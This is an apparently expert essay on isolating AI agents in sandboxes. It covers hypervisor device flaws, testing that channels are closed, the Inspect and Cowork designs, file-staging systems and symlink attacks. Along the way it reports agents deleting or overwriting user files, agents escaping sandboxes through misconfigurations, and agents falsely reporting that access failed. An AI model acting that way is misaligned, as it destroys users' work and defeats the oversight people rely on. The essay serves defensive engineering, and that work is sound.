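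With this arrangement, the provider also has to trust the startup computer. A later Microsoft patent, *Attestation protocol for securely booting a guest operating system* (England, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016), combined the reduced hypervisor with attestation, a way for one machine to prove to another what software it is running.

The 2010 design reduced the interface between guests and trusted code by 79%. Two years later the same team described a finished version, Min-V. *Delusional Boot* (Nguyen, Raj and colleagues) reports that virtual devices accounted for more than half of all vulnerabilities in the hypervisors of the time. Min-V disables every device that cloud guests don't need and removes unneeded functions from the rest. It ran unmodified Windows and Linux, and the only slowdown was a small delay when a guest restarted.

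The 79% refers to the size of the interface, and the "more than half" covers flaws in virtual devices in general, including the storage and network devices that Min-V has to keep, so neither number measures how many attacks Min-V would stop. A guest could still reach some of the flaws in those storage and network devices, though perhaps fewer, since Min-V also trims them. The project does show that a provider can remove most of the interface without rewriting the guests or slowing them down, which weakens the case for leaving it there.

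Amazon's Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, starts with a short list of devices instead of cutting down a long one. The original list had five: a network card, a disk, a direct connection between guest and host called vsock, a serial console, and a minimal keyboard controller used only to stop the machine. Later versions added a few more, for purposes such as managing memory. Firecracker has no floppy drive, USB controller, shared folder or clipboard. It can run with so few devices, without a delusional boot, because its users normally supply a Linux kernel that works without the older ones.

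Researchers are still finding flaws in virtual devices. *Truman*, a paper on a tool that tests these devices with large numbers of unusual inputs, reports 54 new bugs from this line of work in QEMU, VirtualBox, VMware Workstation Pro and Parallels. Six of the bugs received CVE numbers. Most of the 54 may be harmless crashes, but each is in code that a guest can make the host run.

### When "off" leaves the code within reach

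VENOM, a vulnerability disclosed in 2015, was in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller, which handles commands for the drive. Hardly any cloud servers needed a floppy drive by then. A guest could send commands that made the controller write past the end of its memory buffer, which could possibly let the guest run code on the host.

Switching off the floppy drive did not protect hosts from the VENOM flaw. In *VENOM, don't get bitten*, Matousek (2015) wrote for Red Hat that the flaw affected all ordinary PC-type guests on QEMU, even those configured without a floppy drive. QEMU's standard virtual PCs included the floppy controller regardless of the floppy options. CrowdStrike, whose researcher Jason Geffner announced the flaw, blamed an unrelated bug that kept the controller active after an administrator disabled the drive. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, also warned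 that attackers could trigger the flaw when floppy emulation was not available, and reported that VMware and Hyper-V were unaffected.

QEMU's `-nodefaults` option is supposed to leave out the devices that QEMU adds by default. In the mailing-list message *Re: VENOM*, Meissner (2015) said he had been unsure whether the option removed the floppy controller, so he wrote a small program to check and found that it did not. An administrator who used the option could therefore still have had the vulnerable controller.

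Old simulated hardware had security flaws before VENOM. eWeek's *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk* points to a 2007 paper by Tavis Ormandy of Google on attacking hosts from inside their guests. The discussion that Meissner joined credits Ormandy with finding earlier flaws in QEMU's simulated versions of an old graphics card and network card.

In the case of VENOM, an administrator who had disabled the floppy drive would leave the floppy controller out of the attack-surface measure. But an attacker could still send the controller commands, so its contribution was unchanged and the administrator's total would be too low.

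The VMware flaws disclosed in March 2025 raise a similar problem. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) describes three, and says it has information suggesting that attackers had already exploited all of them:

- A flaw in VMCI, an interface for communication between guest and host, let someone with administrator rights in the guest run code in the host process for that virtual machine.
- A flaw in ESXi let someone who controlled that process write to the host's kernel memory and so escape its sandbox.
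- A flaw in HGFS, the shared-folder system, let someone with administrator rights in the guest read memory belonging to the host process.

The advisory lists "None" under "Workarounds" for all three, so Broadcom did not accept disabling HGFS as a mitigation. Disabling shared folders might have worked on some products. Broadcom may not have tested it, or may have preferred that everyone install the update. But an administrator with shared folders off had no assurance of being safe and still needed the update.

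ESXi offers no shared folders, yet Broadcom lists ESXi 7 and 8 among the products affected by the HGFS flaw, so some HGFS code must have remained in the host process. VMware was apparently right that the old HGFS setting made no difference on version 8, but an administrator could easily have taken this to mean that there was no HGFS channel left to close.

The first two flaws also show a weakness in the measure, which adds up resources one at a time even though attackers combine them. It would give a moderate damage score to a flaw in a host process with ordinary rights, but an attacker who could then use that process to reach the kernel would do far more damage than that score reflects.

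Running an agent as an ordinary user in its guest would have made VENOM and the March 2025 flaws harder to use, because the agent would first have to gain administrator rights. Matousek suggests not giving untrusted users those rights, and Broadcom's descriptions of the VMCI and HGFS flaws assume the attacker already has them. This restriction is inconvenient if the agent's work includes installing software. Matousek also notes that operating-system rules on the host that restrict what the QEMU process may do might limit the damage after a successful attack.

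A protection can also be missing because it never started. GitLab, which hosts software projects and runs automated jobs on them, has a sandbox for the agents in those jobs. In 2026 this sandbox could fail to start while the job carried on without protection. A review of the configuration file would not catch this, because the rules can all be correct and still not apply when the sandbox isn't running. GitLab now has a setting that stops the job instead. A fault in the sandbox then halts the work, but that is usually better than running unprotected if the agent reads untrusted material or holds valuable credentials.

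### How strong is a given kind of "off"?

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scheme for comparing agent sandboxes, rates the strength of a defence from 0 to 4. The same scale can separate the things people mean when they say a channel is off. The placements below are judgements, and each could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Strength | What "off" means | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
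| 0 | Nothing enforces the restriction | The sandbox did not start and the job continued | The channel is simply open |
| 1 | A program on the untrusted side restricts itself | An instruction tells the agent not to open a folder, or a preference inside the guest turns off the clipboard | The agent ignores the instruction, or a hostile program changes the preference |
| 2 | The host program that handles the link refuses requests | A hypervisor setting turns off copy and paste, but the code for it is still loaded | The guest exploits a flaw in that code |
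| 3 | A separate layer blocks access | The host's operating system prevents the hypervisor process from opening personal files | The rule is wrong, or the separate layer has a flaw |
| 4 | The link and the code behind it are absent | Firecracker has no USB controller | The attacker has to use another link |

In the VENOM case, leaving the floppy drive out of the configuration rates 0 as a restriction on the floppy controller, although it looked like a 4, because the controller still accepted commands. ESXi's lack of shared folders rates 2 at best, although it also looked like a 4, because a guest could still reach vulnerable HGFS code.

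A higher number isn't always worth the trouble. For an ordinary clipboard on a machine that runs trusted software, a 2 is probably fine. Someone who expects the agent to run hostile code should want a 4 for anything the agent never uses, and at least a 3 for host files whose loss would be serious.

### Testing that a closed channel refuses

Meissner's approach to `-nodefaults` also works for other channels. You can try to use the channel from inside the guest and see what happens.

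1. Run the test while the channel is open, to check that it can succeed. For a clipboard, copy a made-up phrase on the host and read it in the guest. Without this step, a broken test looks the same as a closed channel.
2. Close the channel, then power the virtual machine off and start it again so that the setting takes effect.
3. Try again with the rights the agent will have. Then try as the guest's administrator, since an attacker may gain those rights.
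4. List the devices, mounted folders and network connections visible in the guest. A failed paste shows only that pasting failed, while a device that still appears in the list may still accept commands.
5. On a test machine, make the sandbox fail to start and check that the job stops.
6. Repeat the test after each update of the hypervisor or harness, and after moving the virtual machine to another product.

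Each channel needs its own test. For a shared folder, you can put a harmless file with a distinctive name in it and search for the file from the guest. If the folder is supposed to be read-only, you can also try to change the file. For the network, you can start a small service that accepts connections only from programs on the host, then try to connect to it from the guest. VirtualBox's default network mode may allow the connection. For USB, you can plug in an empty stick and check that it appears only on the host.

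Agents need an extra test, because a tool that runs outside the container may reach things that a command inside it can't. The tester should ask the agent to get the forbidden result through every tool it has, and check the host's records as well as the agent's reply. The agent may report that access failed when it never tried, or give up after one attempt when a second would have worked.

None of these tests would have found the memory error behind VENOM, which took a specialist to discover, though step 4 could have shown that a floppy controller was present on a machine that was supposed to have none. The tests are better at finding wrong settings, which agents can exploit. In March 2026 AISI reported that agents it tested had reached host machines through known misconfigurations, such as host folders mounted with write access.

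## Which channels must stay open for an agent to work?

An agent in an otherwise closed virtual machine needs a way to run commands in the guest and a way to move files in and results out. The agent's loop also needs a connection to the model, but that connection doesn't have to pass through the guest. Some tasks need more, such as a network connection for downloading software, and an operator can open one for those tasks.

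### Commands and files

Inspect, AISI's testing framework, runs on many kinds of sandbox, and each kind has a "back end" that connects it to the framework. Every back end has to provide the same few functions, and three of them do most of the work:

- `exec()` runs a command in the sandbox and returns its output. The caller can choose the folder, the user account and a time limit.
- `write_file()` puts a file into the sandbox.
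- `read_file()` copies a file out.

UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, a guide for people who write back ends, also describes an optional `connection()` function that the agent doesn't need. The function gives a person the commands for logging in to the sandbox from a terminal.

By default, `exec()` returns at most 10 MB of output and `read_file()` at most 100 MB, so that a runaway command can't exhaust the memory of the machine running the test. A file that is too large causes an error, but AISI warns that the built-in back ends cut off the beginning of overlong command output and still report success. A harness that expects structured data may then receive a fragment with no error. AISI recommends writing large results to a file and reading the file.

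The choice of user account matters more for security. Suppose the agent's commands run as an ordinary user, but the harness collects the agent's output file as root, the administrator account. If the agent has replaced that file with a link to a file that only root can read, the harness could expose the protected contents. Inspect can apply a named user's permissions to the link's target, but it doesn't detect which user the agent's tools run as, so the developer has to name that user each time.

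Because all commands and files pass through these functions, a developer can also add checks there. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists an add-on that does this, Arnab Mitra's Policy Sandbox, which wraps another sandbox and controls its commands and file operations. However, checking a command that starts a script doesn't show what the script will do.

### Getting a command into the guest

Starting a command in a container is fairly simple because the container shares the host's kernel. Inspect's Docker back end uses the Docker daemon, the background service that manages containers, to start the process, so no program inside the container has to wait for instructions. However, AISI warns that an agent may gain access to the host if its container can reach the socket on which the daemon accepts requests.

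A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program inside it usually has to receive each command and run it. A guest agent, such as QEMU's, does this and is not an AI agent. Operators can restrict its use from the host. Virtuozzo's *Executing commands in virtual machines* describes a setup in which only users with a particular role may run commands or transfer files through the guest agent. Proxmox, another virtualisation product, lets operators turn communication with the QEMU guest agent on or off for each virtual machine.

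Guest agents can be awkward for moving large files. QEMU's documentation describes the agent's file-reading command as meant for limited debugging, such as looking at a log. Each call reads 4 KB by default and at most 48 MB, so a file at Inspect's 100 MB limit would take at least three calls. The agent also encodes the data as text, which makes it about a third larger in transit.

Inspect's Docker, Podman and Kubernetes back ends use containers and don't need a guest agent. Its Proxmox, Vagrant and Amazon EC2 back ends use virtual machines. The Proxmox back end probably relies on the QEMU guest agent, because that is Proxmox's own way of running commands in a guest. Vagrant normally logs in over SSH, and EC2 machines can use either SSH or an Amazon management agent. An operator should check which channel the back end uses before applying a hardening checklist, because turning off "guest operations"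 or its equivalent could remove the only command channel.

Keeping a guest agent for this purpose seems reasonable. VMware worried mainly that an intruder on the host side could use guest operations to control the guests, but the operator of an agent sandbox wants the host side to have that control. The remaining risk is that an AI agent that gains administrator rights in the guest could replace the guest agent with a program that sends false or malformed replies, which software on the host has to read.

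### Host-guest sockets

A product can also install its own small helper program in the guest and communicate with it over vsock, the direct guest-host connection that Firecracker includes. Programs use vsock much like a network connection, but each address consists of a number for the machine and a port number for the program. On Linux, machine number 2 always means the host.

For example, a helper in guest 5 might wait for connections on port 4000. The harness on the host connects to guest 5 on that port and sends a command. The helper runs it and sends the output back over the same connection. The guest doesn't need a network card for this, so the operator can leave the card out.

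Vsock has its own risks. Ordinary firewall rules don't apply to it because they work on internet addresses. Guests can also open connections to the host, so the operator needs to know which host programs accept them. The code behind vsock may also have flaws. VMware originally built vsock on top of VMCI, the interface in which Broadcom disclosed a serious flaw in March 2025.

A special-purpose helper can offer fewer functions than a general guest agent, but its code is newer and fewer people have attacked it, so it may have more undiscovered flaws. Anthropic reports that in the three products described below, the established hypervisors and system-call filters held, and the flaws appeared in the software its own engineers had written around them.

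Containers may also have helper programs. For some tools, Inspect installs a small server in the sandbox. To run commands as different users for the harness, the server must run as root inside the container.

### The connection to the model

When the agent loop runs inside the guest, the guest needs a route to the model, usually over the network. When the loop runs outside, the guest can do without a network. Inspect works this way by default, with its evaluation process contacting the model from outside the guest.

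The evaluation process then normally holds the key for the model service. UK AISI's *Extensions* describes how a reverse proxy (a server in front of the model service) can handle authentication instead, so that Inspect never has the real key. In Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the guest a token with reduced rights for a single session. Revoking that token leaves the user's own credentials intact.

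A configuration that isolates a sandbox on one back end may not isolate it on another. According to METR, Docker's `network_mode: none` setting removes the container's network interface. On EC2 or Modal, a cloud service, isolation depends on what the provider and the operator have configured, and METR advises checking it first. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* describes back ends for Modal and another cloud service, Daytona, in which Inspect runs on the user's machine and the sandbox runs on the provider's computers. An agent that escaped from such a sandbox would first reach the provider's computers, not the user's machine.

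### Should the loop run inside the guest or outside it?

When the agent loop runs inside the virtual machine, the virtual machine restricts the whole agent program, and no process on the host can grant an exception. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. A persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user approving a request, can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

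Running the agent loop inside the guest has two drawbacks. If the guest fails to start, the agent can't report what went wrong. The loop also shares a machine with the code it runs, so a hostile program that gains enough rights in the guest could alter the loop or steal its session token.

Inspect runs the agent loop outside the sandbox. UK AISI counts this as a security advantage, because everything that happens in the sandbox starts with a command from Inspect. The loop also survives if the sandbox crashes, but it then has to determine what happened. If a command gets no answer within 30 seconds, the command may be slow or the sandbox may have stopped responding. UK AISI now lets back ends report which of these occurred, or that they can't tell. A test that marks slow programs as wrong can use this report to avoid marking the model's answer wrong when the sandbox is broken. Retrying a command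 isn't always safe, because the first attempt may have worked and a second could, for example, add the same line to a file twice. Developers can turn off retries for such commands.

The main security drawback of running the agent loop outside the sandbox is that host software has to handle text from the model and the guest. AISI expects that sandboxed agents may in future use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's Python code, and says it is considering mitigations.

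Claude Code, whose loop runs on the user's machine, has already had a related problem. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a downloaded project's settings file contained a command, which Claude Code ran at startup before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading project settings. In these cases the attacker was whoever wrote the project files, but a model that can write files the harness reads could exploit the same kind of mistake. If the loop had been inside a guest, the command would have run there, where there was less to damage.

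If an agent's loop runs outside the virtual machine but can only pass commands to the guest and read the replies, someone who manipulates the model gains little access beyond the guest, unless the loop itself has a flaw. If the loop can also run commands on the host, the virtual machine may offer almost no protection.

### How Anthropic moved Cowork's boundary

The first version of Cowork ran everything inside a guest virtual machine. It used the host operating system's built-in hypervisor, either Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS or Microsoft's Host Compute Service on Windows. The guest could access only two folders on the host, the workspace the user had chosen and Cowork's `.claude` folder, and this access could be limited to read-only. The agent loop ran as an ordinary Linux user, and Claude was not aware that it was in a sandbox.

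Anthropic designed this version of Cowork on the assumption that Claude would eventually misbehave. A compromised Claude could damage the workspace, but it wasn't supposed to reach anything else unless the user added connectors to other services. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms worked outside the guest's kernel and would have kept working even if Claude had gained root access in the guest. Anthropic kept the four inside the guest minimal because the outer layers provided most of the isolation.

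Any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable, and an office worker would have had little chance of fixing it. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still answer and help debug the problem.

Anthropic says this had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the code Claude runs can access. That is plausible, since running unknown code is probably the most dangerous thing the agent does. But the first version gave a stronger guarantee, because no outer process could grant an exception. Now a program on the host takes instructions from the model, and users depend on Anthropic having written that program carefully. Anthropic's account doesn't give figures for how often the virtual machine failed, so it is hard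 to judge how much the move improved reliability.

**Moving local MCP servers out.** Anthropic then moved Cowork's local MCP servers from the guest virtual machine to the host, where they already ran for the Claude Desktop app. Anthropic says servers inside the guest were harder to audit, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. It adds that some servers couldn't run in the guest at all because they had to work with other programs on the host, such as a local database. Remote MCP servers were unaffected because they never ran on the user's machine.

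This second move seems to carry more security risk. A local MCP server is a whole program that runs outside Cowork's virtual machine and acts on requests the model writes. If it has the user's permissions, a flaw in it could expose files that the virtual machine can't access. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow. Cowork also sends tool calls through proxies that enforce file and network rules and can inspect results before Claude reads them. The proxies can block a bad request or a suspicious reply, but they may not detect what the server does in between.

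An organisation that doesn't need local MCP servers can disable them and avoid most of this drawback. It would still have an outside loop, but the model would have fewer ways to act on the host through that loop.

### Containers for claude.ai, operating-system rules for Claude Code

On claude.ai, the agent runs entirely on Anthropic's servers, and its code runs in a container whose files last for one session. Anthropic's main concern is therefore to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers isolated from one another. Most of the security work before launch was conventional, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot access files on the user's machine.

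These containers use gVisor, which reduces their dependence on the host's kernel. A program in an ordinary container sends its system calls (requests to the kernel) directly to the host. In gVisor, a component called the Sentry handles them instead. The Sentry sometimes makes host system calls, but these don't match the program's calls one for one. For example, when one program in the sandbox reads data from another, the Sentry may need the host only to help coordinate the timing. According to the gVisor project, a filter also blocks the Sentry from making certain host calls, including those that start a new program or open a network connection, though some configurations allow exceptions.

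Claude Code, by contrast, needs access to the host because developers want it to work with the files and programs they already have. Its sandbox runs commands as ordinary processes restricted by Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. They can read files and write inside the workspace, but they can't use the network by default. The sandbox starts quickly, and it reduced permission prompts by 84%. However, it leaves more of the host exposed, because commands run on the developer's own kernel and may be able to read files outside the project.

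| | claude.ai code execution | Claude Code | Cowork, first version | Cowork, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loop** | Anthropic's servers | User's machine | Inside the guest | On the host |
| **Commands** | gVisor container | User's machine, under operating-system rules | Inside the guest | Inside the guest |
| **User's files within reach** | None on the user's machine | Writes in the workspace, reads more widely | Mounted folders | Mounted folders, and whatever local MCP servers can reach |
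| **Time to start** | Container start | Very short | Full virtual machine start | Full virtual machine start |

Developers sometimes run a coding agent in a container and also turn on its operating-system sandbox. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the inner sandbox may be weaker than it looks. The sandboxing tool Bubblewrap runs in a reduced mode inside containers. The coding agent Cursor has a sandbox that needs kernel features the host may lack, and if they are missing, Cursor may run commands without the sandbox and give no warning. NVIDIA therefore treats the container as the minimum protection and the agent's own controls as extras.

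NVIDIA also runs the agent without administrator rights in the container. That is sensible, but AISI advises against relying on it to contain an adversarial model, because a capable model may gain those rights anyway.

### What the host's security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork asked why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which appears to the EDR as a single hypervisor process. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists the same property as part of the protection its sandboxes provide, since processes inside a sandbox are invisible to the host and to other sandboxes.

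Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork after the fact, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. If an agent copied confidential files at noon and the security team collected the logs that evening, the team could investigate the theft but not stop it. Claude Code is easier to monitor because its commands run as ordinary processes on the user's machine, where EDR software can usually observe them.

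An outside loop can recover some of this visibility by logging each command on the host before sending it to the guest. Code in the guest can't erase that log. Inspect's trace logs, for instance, record when each sandbox call begins and ends. Such a log shows that the agent ran a build script, but not which other programs the script started. Monitoring software inside the guest could record those programs, but an agent with root access might disable it or make it send false reports, and the reports would need a channel out of the guest.

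## Which files should an agent be able to read, change and send back?

Even a perfect sandbox doesn't protect the files a user has shared with the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent act without asking.) Of the 290 reports, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting was the most common harm, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

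These figures show what to guard against, but not how often agents damage files. Damage goes unreported when nobody notices it, and probably also when someone restores the file within a minute.

### Why the existing guardrails failed

Zhong and colleagues also compared six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in VS Code. They found three kinds of guardrail.

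The first is a set of rules for the harness's own file tools, such as requiring the agent to ask before writing outside the project. These rules don't cover the shell, so when they block the file-reading tool from opening a file, the agent can often print it with a shell command. Of the 290 reports, 77 involved this loophole.

Most of the harnesses therefore also compare shell commands with lists of forbidden and permitted patterns. Claude Code had about 150 such rules, and Copilot's took up 5,600 lines of code. But many commands can delete a file, and a harmless-looking command can run a script that does anything. Filters failed in this way in 52 reports.

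Sandboxes restrict which files a command can reach, so an agent can't get around them by rewording the command. In 41 reports, the restrictions didn't suit the work. Sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, so users turned them off or agreed to rerun commands outside them. They also let agents delete project files inside the sandbox. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

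### Mounts, copies and staged changes

A **live mount** gives the agent the user's own files, so each edit takes effect on the host at once. Undoing a mistake requires a backup or a version history. Git, the usual tool for version history, may not be enough. It records only selected files, often leaving out large files and secrets, and it stores the history in a `.git` folder that an agent with write access can delete.

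With **copy in and copy out**, the harness puts copies of the files into the sandbox and later collects the results, as Inspect does. The agent can damage only the copies until somebody brings the results back. If the user has edited the originals in the meantime, copying whole files back would erase those edits.

Ark, a research agent described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), copies the project to a temporary folder and never modifies the original. It also shows the user each proposed change and asks for approval before applying it to the copy.

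A copy protects the original only if the programs the agent runs can't reach the original. In one test in *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, the agent was given a program for renaming files that also secretly created junk files. The agent tried the program on copies in a temporary folder, and the copies looked fine. But the program contained the path of the real workspace and put ten junk files there. In another run, the agent gave the program a different root folder, so the same path led inside the test area. The agent found the junk files there, rejected the program and renamed the files itself.

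With **staged changes**, the agent appears to edit the real files, but the system holds its changes separately until the user accepts or rejects them.

| Method | What a mistaken or hijacked agent can damage | Can the user undo it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live mount with write access | Any file in the folder, at once | Only from a backup or an intact version history | Mistakes take effect before anyone sees them |
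| Copy in and copy out | The copy, and the original once somebody copies bad results back | Yes, by discarding the copy beforehand | The two versions can drift apart |
| Staged changes | The staged version, and the original once the user accepts it | Yes, until the user accepts | It needs special software and an attentive reviewer |

None of these methods can undo a leak. If the agent has read a password and sent it somewhere, discarding the copy doesn't make the password secret again.

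### A file system that waits for approval

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a staging system for Linux. It is a file system, the part of an operating system that stores and finds files, and it sits on top of the computer's existing one.

1. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as their whole view of the disk, so every file access passes through it.
2. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and lets the command change the copy. The agent sees the new version, and the original stays as it was.
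3. YoloFS records deletions and renames in a map of the disk. Renaming a huge file only changes the map, so it copies nothing.
4. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

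Staging can't undo a leak, so YoloFS controls reading separately. Suppose a build command runs a malicious library that tries to read the user's SSH key. YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user whether to allow access to that file. If nobody answers in time, it denies access. The user can also save the answer as a rule.

Each path has one of five rights: allow everything, allow reading but ask before writing, allow reading only, ask about everything, or deny everything. A folder's right applies to everything below it unless a more specific rule overrides it. This suits agents fairly well, because the user can start with a few broad rules and add exceptions as the work requires them.

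YoloFS covers only files, so a command that changes an online database or sends an email takes effect immediately. YoloFS also adds 2,700 lines of new code to the host's kernel, where a flaw could be serious, so it would be unwise to use it as the only barrier around hostile code.

### What YoloFS caught

In the first experiment, Zhong and colleagues set 11 small tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a code style checker also deleted source files. They ran Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the tasks with and without YoloFS.

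Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided or questioned the damage in one of the 11 tasks. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. In the other three, it saw the changes but thought they were normal. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the old one, and Claude took this to be how deployment worked.

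The original files survived in all 11 tasks because the changes were only staged. But in those three, a real user would have had to spot the problem. The study used a program in place of the user, so it didn't measure how often people would spot it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that users might miss such problems, though a list of deleted files is much easier to judge than a shell command. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, and damage would be harder to notice in a large one.

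The second experiment measured the burden on legitimate work. It consisted of 112 routine operations, such as copying or deleting a file, some of them outside the project folder.

| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS halved how often Claude Code interrupted the user, without reducing its success. Codex used a different method and interrupted the user just as rarely. It tried each command in a sandbox and asked the user only when the command had to run outside it. Each task was a single operation, so the experiment shows little about longer work sessions.

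Reading and writing large files on YoloFS was at most 2% slower than on the ordinary file system. In a realistic job that built the Linux kernel several times, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds at the end, when YoloFS applied the changes to more than 100,000 files.

### Read-only, read-write and no-delete

Cowork offers three modes for a mounted folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without delete.

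**Read-only** access is right for reference material, such as a folder of past contracts the agent needs to consult. The host should refuse writes to these files, because if only the guest marks the mount as read-only, a program with administrator rights in the guest can remount it as writable.

An agent can leak a file even if it can only read it, and coding agents have broad read access by default. According to OpenAI, Codex's default mode can read files almost anywhere on the computer. Anthropic warns in its documentation that commands in Claude Code's sandbox can too, including files that hold credentials.

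**Read-write** access suits files that the task is meant to change, preferably where those changes can be undone. For this reason, OpenAI recommends giving Codex write access to a folder under version control and read-only access to one without it. Codex also keeps the `.git` folder read-only inside a writable project, which preserves the history needed to undo changes.

**Read-write without delete** seems a good compromise for an office worker who wants documents edited and none lost, but it only helps with deletion. The study of 290 reports found even more overwriting. Agents replaced working code with placeholders and cut files down to zero bytes, which a no-delete rule allows. The rule also has to cover renaming, because moving one file over another destroys the file being replaced. I would still keep a backup when using this mode.

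### Links that lead out of the folder

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. When a program opens the link, the operating system normally opens the file it points to, which can be anywhere on the disk.

Suppose a harness lets the agent write only inside `/work`, and the agent tries to write to `/work/notes.txt`. The harness allows this because the path begins with `/work`. But `notes.txt` is a link to a settings file in the user's home folder, so the write changes that file. To prevent this, the harness has to follow the link and check where it leads before allowing the write. Anthropic gives the same advice, based on its work on Cowork.

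In July 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw of this kind, called GhostApproval, in six coding assistants. Commey (2026) notes in *Names Are Not Objects* that the assistants' approval prompts showed the link's name, so users thought they were approving a change to a project file. Some of the vendors have since released patches, according to the OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026).

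A virtual machine helps because a program in the guest normally follows a link to a path on the guest's own disk, where the user's home folder doesn't exist. The link becomes dangerous again when a program on the host opens it, for instance while copying results out.

Resolving the link once isn't always enough, because a program running at the same time could swap a folder for a link after the check and before the harness opens the file. Commey's macOS system, ZTAC, opens the path one folder at a time, refuses any link it meets, and compares the identity number of the file it reached with that of the file it checked. It also prevents the agent's programs from leaving other programs running. The swap worked in 10 of 10 trials with both protections off, and never worked with either one on.

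Hard links are harder to handle because a hard link is a second ordinary name for the same file, with no pointer to follow. A rule that protects `.env` therefore doesn't cover the same contents under another name. ZTAC requires approval before reading any file with more than one name, and won't start a program while the workspace contains such a file. This also blocks some harmless projects, including ones that Git has copied from elsewhere on the same disk.

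### Keeping credentials out of the guest

Path rules can fail in all these ways, so secrets are safest outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's internal exercise, the stolen cloud credentials were in a file the agent could read.

Claude Code's optional masking feature lets the agent use a credential without seeing it. Commands in the sandbox receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real credential in requests to services the user has allowed. If an attacker persuades the agent to print the credential, only the placeholder appears.

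Masking needs careful setup, according to Anthropic's documentation:

- Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials, so it protects only the files and variables that the user names.
- The user can mark which part of a file is secret with a search pattern. If the pattern finds nothing, the default is to leave the real file readable.
- The protection covers sandboxed commands. Claude's own file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox and needs a separate rule.
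- On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file instead of replacing its contents, so a program that logs in with that file stops working.

Masking a credential also doesn't stop the agent from using it with the permitted services. If a token has permission to delete an online database, the agent can delete the database whether or not the token is masked, so the token itself should have limited rights.

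### When the host runs what the agent wrote

Some host programs run commands contained in files that come out of the sandbox. Code editors can run tasks listed in a project's settings when the user opens the folder. Git runs small programs called hooks at certain moments, such as before saving a change. An agent's harness may read a configuration file that tells it which MCP servers to start. A hijacked agent that writes one of these files can wait for a trusted program to run the contents with the user's full permissions.

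The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Pillar Security escaped the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity coding environment in 2026. Pillar's chief executive, Ziv Karliner, argued in an SC Media column that the security boundary must include every system that trusts or acts on an agent's output. His company sells agent security, but the argument is sound.

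Harmful files can also come from outside the agent. In Claude Code's three startup flaws, the program read files in downloaded projects before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic learned to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, sets out three controls that the company's security testers consider mandatory. One limits network connections. The other two concern files:

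- The operating system must block writes outside the workspace. Many files in a home folder run automatically or tell programs where to send data. The user may approve some exceptions, but not for the most sensitive paths.
- The agent must not change its own configuration files, hooks or extensions anywhere, including inside the workspace. The user can edit them by hand, but can't approve a change by the agent.

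NVIDIA's further recommendations include blocking reads outside the workspace, keeping secrets away from the agent, running the whole code editor in the sandbox, giving the sandbox its own kernel, and clearing sandboxes out regularly so that old code and secrets don't accumulate. Limits on reading probably come second because a stolen secret is of little use to an attacker if it can't leave the machine, though a permitted service can sometimes be used to send it out.

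I think the ban on users approving an agent's configuration changes is right, even though people do ask agents to set up their tools. An attacker who controls the agent also controls the explanation the user reads, and one mistaken click could weaken every later restriction. The agent can still suggest the new lines for the user to paste in.

Claude Code's sandbox similarly stops commands from writing to Claude Code's settings, hooks and MCP configuration, and to editor settings and Git hooks in the project folder. Users can't exempt individual files, but the sandbox is off unless they turn it on.

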